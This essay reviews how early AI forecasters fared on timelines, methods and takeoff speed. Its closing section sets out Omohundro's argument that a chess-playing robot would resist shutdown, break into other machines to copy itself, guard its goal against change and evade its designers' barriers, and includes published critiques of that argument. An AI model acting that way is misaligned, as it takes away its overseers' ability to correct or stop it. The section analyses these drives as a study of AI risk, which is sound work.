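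Forecasters also had to choose which kind of computer to base their dates on. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. That is 1,500 times the speed in the example above, which brings every date forward by about sixteen years. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He instead forecast when a computer that powerful would cost about $1,000.

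### What the formula leaves out

This kind of forecast estimates when computers will be fast enough for AI, but somebody still has to write the program. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec in the 1970s, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, trends in computing power could not have predicted when AI would arrive.

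The programmer Tim Tyler says that hardware estimates therefore give only a lower bound, the earliest date at which AI could arrive. But AI could arrive even earlier, because a good program might need much less computing than the brain does. As an extreme example, Moravec credited the brain with 10¹⁴ operations a second but rated a person doing general-purpose calculation at under one instruction a second. A pocket calculator can beat a brain at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of its computing power, so the computing a machine needs to match a brain depends heavily on the task.

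The formula also has no term for data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, and collecting them was an idea someone had to come up with. Bostrom had thought that cameras and microphones could already supply all the input a learning machine would need.

The brain estimates also leave out training. They are for running a mind that has already learned what it knows, and a person takes about twenty years to grow up. A computer as fast as a brain might need twenty years too, which is a long time to wait for the result of one experiment. To finish in a month, the computer would have to run 240 times as fast. That takes another eight doublings, or twelve years, and moves the first date in the example from 2023 to 2035.

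### Measuring the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. The retina picks out edges and movement in about ten images a second, each with a million points. A program needed about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

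Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. To examine positions as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a general-purpose computer would have needed to run 3 × 10¹² instructions a second. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

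Bostrom took Moravec's figure as his lower estimate and calculated the upper one from the number of connections in the brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry signals roughly 100 times a second. At five bits per signal, that comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which Bostrom gave as 10¹⁷. He suspected the true figure was lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so carry the same signal.

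Kurzweil made a similar calculation in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, assuming fewer connections, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used 10¹⁶.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Which computer | When it would be fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 machine | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 |
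| Bostrom, 1998, lower estimate | 10¹⁴ | Best supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

These men were good at forecasting hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintoshes. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That exceeded his lower estimate within the range of years he had given.

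He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. By the most optimistic estimate, then, a computer as powerful as a brain existed seven years before AlexNet but led to no major advance in AI. Moravec could reply that AI researchers couldn't use it. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain were also diverging. Bostrom noted that simulating a whole brain in the detail planned by a new Swiss project would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times Moravec's figure.

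### The dates for human-level AI

Moravec's first dates were much too early. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain in about ten years by wiring a million chips together. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in 1978, outlines a system for "achieving human equivalence, perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded such a project. Over the same years, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10¹² to 10¹³, and later to 10¹⁴. But his date for human-level machines hardly changed from 1988 onwards. In his book that year he predicted them within fifty years, and in his next book he predicted them by 2040.

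People still disagree about what Hans Moravec predicted in his 1988 book. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated him as having forecast human-level AI for about 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano called this an uncharitable misreading and thought Moravec had meant something like 2010 to 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo went back to the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way in fifty. His reading agrees with Moravec's own later account, so it is probably unfair to hold the 2010 date against Moravec.

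Bostrom's paper made a case for superintelligence by about 2033, though he later explained that he was asking people to take that date seriously, not predicting it. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he assumed a slower doubling time of two years and still expected the best supercomputer to reach his upper estimate before 2019, but he conceded that it was harder to predict when the software would arrive.

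Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, gives his date for the singularity as about 2045. Neither date has arrived, but in a 1999 book he also made smaller predictions about life in 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided these into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had rated himself right on 102 out of 108 predictions in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

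Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He thought even 30% correct was far better than chance, since many of the predictions were quite specific. But as several readers objected, nobody knows what score chance would produce. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for saying that most roads would stay as they were. The AI researcher Carl Shulman added that many of the predictions would come true or fail together because they rested on the same trend in chips. The exercise is a good reason not to take Kurzweil's word for his own accuracy, but it provides little evidence about his forecast for 2029.

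Of the four, only Legg published a full probability distribution before the boom. In a blog post of December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he said he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025, and wanted to be more precise. His most likely year was still 2025. The mean of his distribution was 2028, because he also gave some chance to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

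Shulman objected that this was very narrow. He said Legg needed a good explanation of why people with similar knowledge who gave quite different dates were wrong, and gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, who studies the mind and AI at MIT and disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right. He said hardly anyone followed both neuroscience and AI with human-level machines in mind, and the few he had asked gave roughly the same dates as he did, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

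In an interview with Alexander Kruel, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which makes the end of his range much later. At the end of 2011 he said his forecast was unchanged and predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. In 2022 DeepMind, the company he co-founded, announced Gato, which played video games, captioned pictures, chatted and controlled a robot arm. Gato didn't process sound and came about three years late, but the prediction was close for one made eleven years earlier.

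### Which dates are still open

As of October 2026, people disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Some argue that anyone in 2006 who saw a program write code, describe pictures and discuss a contract would have called it general intelligence, and they accuse the doubters of changing the definition. The doubters reply that AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so "as smart as a human" may never describe any machine well.

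Legg now avoids some of this ambiguity by forecasting two targets. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, in The Decoder, reports that by "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would include feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. His single target in 2009, "roughly human level", could describe either.

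If human-level AI is defined generously, the year Legg favoured was right or very nearly right, and Kurzweil and Moravec predicted it somewhat too late. Under a strict definition, the forecasts remain open until 2029 for Kurzweil, 2033 for Bostrom, 2036 for Legg's range and about 2040 for Moravec. Only Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s have already proved wrong. If human-level AI in the strict sense has still not arrived in 2041, all four will have predicted it too early.

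In 2009 Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny his forecast had come true when it did. They might well do so, but he could also use this prediction as an excuse if his forecast turns out to be wrong.

These dates look good for forecasts made between 1988 and 2009. Yudkowsky's 1996 hardware estimates also pointed to the 2020s, but he did much worse when he dropped the method and settled on about 2008.

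### What would run on the computers

Moravec's forecast of how AI would work, as distinct from when it would arrive, was better than people usually give him credit for. He noticed that programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-made rules when computers were slow and learned from examples once computers were faster, and he expected learning of all sorts to matter more as computers grew more powerful. He thought big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would "process large training sets under careful human supervision", and the company would copy the results into every robot it sold. AI companies now work in much this way, training a model in one enormous run and supplying it to millions of users. But he was writing about robots, and he expected physical skill to keep pace with reasoning better than it has.

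Bostrom also chose the right family of methods. He dismissed Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, and argued for networks that learn as a child does. His best evidence was an experiment on newborn ferrets. When experimenters rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part learned to respond to visual features. He inferred that the cortex is a fairly general learning machine and that engineers might need to copy only a few simple rules.

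But he doubted backpropagation, the training method that later succeeded, which works backwards from a network's errors. He wrote that it was fine for up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He had more hope for Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together. AlexNet, a network trained with backpropagation, had 650,000 neurons.

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use in 2019. He was right about neural networks, which were out of fashion when he made the prediction. Genetic algorithms, which develop programs through random variation and selection, never became central to AI.

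Legg had more evidence when he wrote ten years later, in 2009. He thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with one system that learns from rewards and another, the cortex, that builds layers of increasingly abstract patterns. Researchers already understood the first system fairly well. He guessed that deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning, and several related techniques would produce a good enough version of the second within ten years. He recommended papers by Hinton and Bengio to his readers.

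In 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern judged that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons. Legg based his dates half on the growth of computing power, which held up, and half on enthusiasm for discoveries about the brain. DeepMind pursued many of those discoveries, but most of that work is now forgotten, and the transformer draws very little on neuroscience. Gwern's judgment seems fair, though a little harsh on Moravec, whose account of training has lasted better than Legg's neuroscience.

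### Did any of them foresee 2012?

Bostrom thought that neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles "by year 2012" for engineers to copy them. He called this a wild guess and got the date by adding fifteen years to the year he was writing. Hinton's group did make its deep learning breakthrough in 2012, but the match is a coincidence, because neuroscientists had not reached that understanding by then and the group did not need it.

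Moravec wrote that AI researchers had worked with computers of about one million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because their budgets fell as fast as computer prices, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful. Since 1990, he said, the power available to AI programs had doubled every year, and machines were beginning to read, recognise speech and drive. "And it is still only spring," he wrote. "Wait until summer." He correctly forecast that better hardware would bring steadily better results. But he compared this progress to a flood rising slowly over a landscape, and gave no sign of expecting one technique to take over the field within a year or two.

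Legg came closest. He wrote that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second on the arithmetic neural networks use, as many as Moravec had once thought a whole brain needed. He had also read a paper in which weaker cards trained deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. He concluded that the obstacle was probably now finding the right algorithms, not computing power. Less than three years later, a deep network trained on two graphics cards won the ImageNet contest. Legg had identified the technique and the hardware and expected results within the decade, though he did not predict that win or name a year for the boom.

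Legg was also worried. He told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, and put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Moravec and Kurzweil welcomed the machines they predicted. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom mentioned a possible threat to human survival and expected people to build superintelligence with or without a guarantee of safety. So the people with the best record on timing overlapped only partly with the people who worried, and the overlap was mostly Legg. He had more specialist knowledge than most of the early advocates, and much of his confidence in his dates came from what he was reading in machine learning and neuroscience.

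### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2021 essay, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", Yudkowsky argued that nobody can predict when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. He reasoned that brains and AIs use computation differently, so the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain also runs on about twenty watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with twenty watts, and he thought that counting operations was no better. How much computing an AI needs depends on its algorithm, so forecasters can't work out the amount until somebody has the algorithm.

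Shulman defended the forecasters by pointing out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He thought hardware explained more of the progress. A forecast of AI based on its inputs should therefore give the most weight to hardware.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, was not persuaded and asked whether anyone could turn Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that rephrased what people typed, into a rival to GPT-3 by running it on a bigger computer. Mark Xu, another safety researcher, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more computing power helps, and that beyond it more power barely helps. On his account, the main use of a new algorithm is to let people keep benefiting from faster machines after the old one has stopped improving.

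Christiano described tests of Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, against a much later program. Modern software would have cut the spending on computing needed to win that championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of well over 1,000. By this measure hardware mattered more. But software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because nobody could make the old program that good just by running it on faster machines.

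Yudkowsky is right about the comparison with the brain. The brain estimates in use by 2005 ranged from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁹, and forecasters could not tell which of them mattered, or whether any did. His argument is much weaker against the other half of the method, which was to follow the trend in computing power. Computing power was one of the main things holding neural networks back, so anyone who expected AI to improve with it was following the right variable. Forecasters used the brain estimate to pick a date on that trend, and Moravec and Legg may have been lucky in the dates they got.

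Gwern made a related point in Moravec's defence, that Moravec had treated cheap hardware as something researchers need before the real work can begin, and had not committed to how long that work would take. Read that way, Moravec's claim is more modest than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but less useful to anyone who wants a date for AI's arrival.

### The model of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was the most elaborate version of the method. She tried to fix its most important omission for neural networks by estimating the computing needed to train a system as well as to run it. Nobody knew how much computing training would take, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and another was all the computation evolution did to produce brains. She gave most of the weight to anchors based on the computation needed to train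 a neural network about as powerful as the brain with existing methods. She then turned these amounts into dates by allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

The anchors produced very different forecasts. According to Kosoy, the growing-up anchor was only about ten times beyond the largest models of the day, which implied that AI was very close, while the evolution anchor implied it was a long way off. Jacob Cannell, who otherwise sided with Shulman, complained that the report spread its probability over many anchors, most of which had little engineering behind them, and that readers would take away only the median.

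The report underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, a factor that hardware extrapolation had always left out. Cotra took her rate from the only study then available and rounded it down, but algorithms have since improved much faster. Most of her other inputs held up reasonably well. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, she moved her own median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. She said the change came mainly from more thought and discussion, not from events.

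## Whether the early advocates foresaw how AI would be built

In 2009 Shane Legg expected something like deep learning to produce human-level AI. Hardly any other early advocates did, and for most of its first decade the Singularity Institute hoped to build AI by a quite different method. Eliezer Yudkowsky did most of the institute's writing about method, so the debate over whether the advocates foresaw the technology is mostly about what he thought of neural networks.

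### Programming thought by hand

In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of a mailing list, suggested copying the brain's networks. He wrote that artificial networks were very simple but already worked well on some tasks, so people could expect memory, analogy, imagination and intuition to emerge from them too. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* that this idea was "flat wrong". He thought the same of classical AI, the attempt to produce thought by applying rules to symbols. He wrote that thought "has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". He recommended Copycat as a model. This program, by Douglas Hofstadter, handles analogies by breaking them into small parts.

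Charpentier's guess has lasted much better than the reply, although he gave little reason for it.

Yudkowsky kept to his plan for years. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a recruiting page from about 2005, in which he said his theory of AI was deep enough for a very small team of brilliant people to do the work. Ben Garfinkel suspects the design documents from this period have held up badly, though he admits he skimmed one and did not properly read another.

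### The post of November 2008

Most of the later argument is about "Logical or Connectionist AI?", which Yudkowsky published on 17 November 2008. Connectionism is another name for the neural network approach. He wrote that strangers kept asking him whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if there were only two kinds of AI.

He believed that the old symbolic systems, which were based on logic, would never produce general intelligence, "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He was more polite about neural networks than his critics tend to remember. He said that backpropagation, the method used to train them, worked well in practice on a wide range of problems and involved deeper mathematics than the logic programs did.

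The marketing of neural networks annoyed him. Enthusiasts presented them as a rebellion against cold logic, and argued that because logical AI had failed, networks would succeed. He called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, since the same reasoning could blame AI's failure on a lack of lemon glazing. He also pointed out that neural networks had themselves been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. He drew no firm conclusion from that, but objected to being told that they were "still the new revolutionary idea in AI".

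Yudkowsky did not claim in the post that neural networks could never work, but he gave no hint that they soon would. He also discussed an Arabic translator that Google had built from a huge collection of text, with nobody on the team who spoke Arabic. Somebody at a conference the day before had told him how impressive this was, but Yudkowsky thought it no more significant than the fact that Deep Blue's programmers were poor chess players. He cared about which algorithm Google had used, and Peter Norvig, who was also at the conference, told him that it was roughly a Bayesian one, based on the rules of probability. The example looks different now because the team had replaced knowledge of Arabic with an enormous amount of text, and companies later took much the same approach to building language models.

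He drew a better lesson from the history of backpropagation, one that holds whatever one thinks of neural networks. The first simple neural network dated from 1957, and by his count researchers took another seventeen years to work out how to train a network with more layers. The answer looks so easy in hindsight that he would have guessed it took them a couple of hours. If smart people needed seventeen years for that, he argued, nobody should put off work on the theory of safe AI on the grounds that AI was thirty years away.

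LessWrong's readers were rereading his old posts in 2012. MinibearRex (2012) reposted this one on 29 October, the month of the AlexNet result, and nobody commented.

### The disagreement over what he meant

Gwern, who followed neural networks closely for years, says Yudkowsky never denied they could work. On this reading, Yudkowsky objected that nobody could see how a network reached its decisions, which would make a powerful one very hard to trust. Gwern says Yudkowsky was wrong only about timing, and that he himself and practically everyone else on LessWrong who had looked into neural networks made the same mistake. In 2008 even the field's keenest promoters had little to show except prizes for recognising handwritten digits.

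The best evidence for this reading is another 2008 piece by Yudkowsky, an essay on AI as a global risk. In it he called neural networks opaque and described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field ends up with powerful, mature techniques that combine to make unsafe AI, and nobody can build a safe one "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch". This conditional warning about method comes closer to describing the present than anything in the November post. But he can't have settled on opacity as an objection to neural networks, because in the November post he called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program. His reason was that more of the thinking happens inside the computer, where somebody can look at it.

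Other readers think Yudkowsky was wrong. One collected remarks from his posts of those years, in which he called himself "no fan of neurons" and wrote that a standard neural network resembled a brain about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". The reader asked whether someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have written these things. Paul Christiano added that many people used to expect human-like abilities from networks roughly the size of a human brain, and that this view had aged quite well. Yudkowsky had mocked that kind of size comparison.

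Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the neural networks of 2007 were not good enough, and that researchers still had to find better designs and wait for faster computers. One suggested that if he had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid encouraging people. The critic answered that someone who wants to keep a secret can say nothing, and can still claim credit later by publishing a cryptographic hash of his prediction and revealing the text once it comes true. Yudkowsky did neither, and publicly ridiculed the idea that neural networks had potential.

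Yudkowsky has since conceded part of this. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected AI researchers to reach human-level AI just by stacking more layers of transformers, and that "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Gwern is right that this was a narrower admission than "neural networks don't work". But Yudkowsky was admitting that he had misjudged how far the technique would go, which is a bigger mistake than misjudging when it would get there. On another occasion he said that his early judgments of how important human-level AI would be had held up well, but he credited Demis Hassabis with predicting that deep learning would work at all, and Dario Amodei with predicting that bigger networks would keep improving.

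### A critic corrects her memory

In 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, writing that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to human-level AI, and that he had never explained why he changed his mind. A reader said she had made this up, and quoted the sentence about the computer the size of the moon. She insisted that she had seen him say it in a Facebook group. Another reader asked her to find the discussion, because it would count against Yudkowsky's record if she was right.

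In January 2026 she found the old comments. She then added notes to her posts to say that she had misremembered important details of the exchanges she had with Yudkowsky and a colleague of his between about 2016 and 2018, and that readers should treat her account as unreliable.

Few people check their memories so thoroughly or correct them in public. Much of the other evidence about when Yudkowsky changed his mind is just as weak. One reader guessed that the turning point was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because he had heard someone who had worked at MIRI say that it surprised Yudkowsky. People's writings from the time deserve far more weight than their own or their opponents' memories ten years later.

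A MIRI employee in the discussion said that how AI was built had never mattered much to Yudkowsky's argument. He said you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. That is a reasonable defence of the warning about danger, but anyone who accepts it can't also credit the advocates with foreseeing the technology.

### Why deep learning was a surprise

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft from about 2019, Gwern tries to explain why he and nearly everybody else ignored neural networks for so long. He argues that researchers who already had the right techniques could have got impressive results years earlier on a supercomputer, and the results would have justified the cost. But finding those techniques required a great many failed experiments on the supercomputer, and nobody would pay for that. The experiments had to wait until they cost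 next to nothing. By then a single gaming processor was enough to set a record, so progress seemed sudden.

Neural networks looked worse than they were for the same reason. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building in what they already know about the problem. A general method that learns everything from examples does badly then, even if it would easily win with a thousand times more computing power. It loses the contests, then the funding, and then the people who might have improved it. Anyone who promises that it will work on the computers of 2010 or 2030 sounds like a wishful thinker and can't prove otherwise.

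Gwern doubts that any single discovery could have changed this. He thinks backpropagation would have been little use in the 1950s because there was hardly anything to train with it. He says that residual networks, a design that helps researchers train very deep networks, had no effect when they appeared in the 1980s, and that researchers reinvented them in 2015.

His account fits the history of AlexNet well, but it is hard to test because AI has only one history. A LessWrong reader objected that if somebody had sent recent AI papers back to 2008 without any new hardware, researchers would have made a lot of progress quickly, which suggests that they lacked ideas more than hardware. Gwern could answer that those papers report experiments that nobody in 2008 could have afforded to run.

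Gwern cannot remember any graph of neural network performance that Yudkowsky should have believed at the time. If Gwern is right, Yudkowsky had a good excuse for doubting neural networks. But there was a graph of computing power, and Hans Moravec and a few others expected learning machines to improve as computing power grew. Yudkowsky knew their argument and rejected it.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

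Computing power was also an issue in Yudkowsky's argument with Robin Hanson, the economist who had started the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated there in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. A 741-page book collects the debate and later additions.

Both men thought that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about the takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else, "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He imagined a small team, much like the amateur AI projects of the day, finding some deep insights and writing a program that could reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this.

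Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single project getting far ahead. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big insights. He expected most of an AI's ability to come from how much it knew and how much computing power it had.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post, searches the book for predictions that later events could test. ("Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local takeoff.) The scorer compared the two men by asking whose readers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

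### Computing power

Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He gave a "rough estimate" that a mind of about human intelligence could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one. Hanson wrote, some time after IBM's Watson won at Jeopardy! in 2011, that AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did more or less that with AlexNet.

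Some readers who commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought this verdict too harsh. One cited estimates that better algorithms now contribute more each year than extra computing power. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a trained language model, so thinking may need little computing power and only the search for the right program may need a lot. The scorer replied that models that fit on a laptop are much less capable than the big ones and don't keep learning. Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on a machine far weaker than a laptop.

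In a discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that recent AI needed so much computing because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop could not run a mind. But human researchers were always going to do the work, so a forecast of how they would do it should have allowed for their limitations. In conversations with Ngo in late 2021, Yudkowsky also accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view.

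### Data

Both men were partly wrong about data. Hanson thought that an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge, and in 2008 he admired Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, for how much it contained. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. As a test, he suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc could do only a little counting and logic. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and by 2011 Hanson had conceded that it might have the wrong content or the wrong format.

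In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said that it had improved by discarding centuries of human knowledge, and that he would have expected this but Hanson would not have. According to the 2023 scoring, Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge.

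Later systems fit Hanson's view better. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and companies train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter, but the project he admired relied on people typing it in by hand. Neither man expected a machine to learn it by predicting the next word.

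### General methods

Every AI project of 2008 seemed to have its own design. Yudkowsky inferred that an improvement to one AI would be of little use to another, so a project that got ahead would stay ahead. Hanson answered that new technologies tend to begin in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on one. Researchers later settled on neural networks, and to a large extent on the transformer, so an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, pictures and text at once. Hanson was clearly right on this point, and he made his prediction from the history of technologies such as steam cars and pneumatic mail, without special knowledge of neural networks.

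It is less clear who was right about whether AIs can share what they have learned. The scorer favoured Hanson again, because researchers routinely reuse parts of trained networks and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging the strengths of their connections. Readers objected that this merging works only if the networks shared the early part of their training. They also said companies mostly train new models from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

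Yudkowsky claims he was right about generality. He says that Hanson thought an AI would need separate training for each subject, that he himself argued one design could cover many, and that GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had expected. He remembers telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The scorer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did argue there that an AI could hardly do biology research as well as people unless its mind could also learn many other jobs. That supports his claim about breadth, but it is not a prediction that the design would be simple.

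He has a better claim to foresight on whether human-level AI or brain uploading would come first. Hanson thought it slightly more likely that computers would run scanned copies of human brains before anyone wrote a human-level AI. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

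Yudkowsky has said that history bore out his views better than Hanson's. The 2023 scoring puts Hanson slightly ahead, though the result could be anything from a draw to a large win for Hanson. Garfinkel also thinks Hanson's side of the argument fits the past decade better, but says Hanson was clearly not imagining anything like deep learning. One reviewer of the scoring doubted the whole exercise, comparing predictions that people can still argue about after the event to astrology. That criticism seems too harsh for the predictions about computing power and Cyc, where each man made a definite claim and one of them was wrong. Hanson, an economist reasoning from how other technologies had developed, was closer on how people would build AI.

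### Has the takeoff begun?

The main question in the debate, how fast the takeoff would be, is still open. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had developed nanotechnology, and that it might take "some number of years" to bring the AI to the critical point. Garfinkel still found the forecast extreme and the reasons for it weak. One reason was that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. But a short program may still need a huge computer. Reflecting later on his post, Garfinkel narrowed his complaint. He said only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet answered many of the possible arguments for a slow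 one.

Yudkowsky's view of who would build advanced AI has held up badly so far, since the leading systems come from large companies with vast amounts of hardware. His view of how fast it would arrive is harder to test. By his own description, he expects business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, so ordinary years aren't evidence against him. Christiano, who has more or less inherited Hanson's side of the argument, found this frustrating and offered to bet with him on nearly anything measurable. He said that if their forecasts for the next five years were the same, Yudkowsky should not claim afterwards that those years had supported his view.

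The best evidence from 2026 is the paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues on automating AI research. The tenfold speed-up they consider possible would take about a year and a half, which is far slower than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" but still an explosion by any normal standard. This is a projection, because it assumes that AI does all the research, which no AI does yet. If experiments turn out to need more computing power as AI systems grow, an AI in a basement would have to wait for more chips, which is much the same issue that Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about in 2008.

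## Whether the arguments about danger fit the systems that were built

The early advocates were mostly wrong about how people would build AI, but they could still be right about the danger because they usually meant their warnings to apply to any method. Steve Omohundro told a conference in March 2008 that he didn't care whether an intelligent system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He said all of them were "subject to the same kinds of pressures". Readers can therefore check the claims in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), against today's chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves).

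### The robot that plays chess

Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumed that it was intelligent in the sense that it takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it tries to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would help it play, so it breaks into other machines and copies itself onto them. It protects its goal from being changed, because it would play less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to play draughts. It also improves its own software and tries to get around any barrier its designers put in the way.

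The technical part of the argument is about consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money, and a rival can exploit this. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids all such traps only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a single numerical score, its utility function. Omohundro inferred that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for and remove these traps, and end up maximising one well-defined score.

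Omohundro (2008) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives* that the drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so careful design might prevent them. Armstrong and colleagues separated the claim that a machine of ordinary design could develop these drives from the claim that it very likely would. They thought the first claim nearly certain, since each drive helps with almost any goal, but the second needs further assumptions. People are intelligent, yet many turn down powerful careers and some avoid becoming more rational. People also often break the rules of the theorem without losing much. A machine might even avoid turning itself into a strict maximiser because it would risk permanently losing some of its values.

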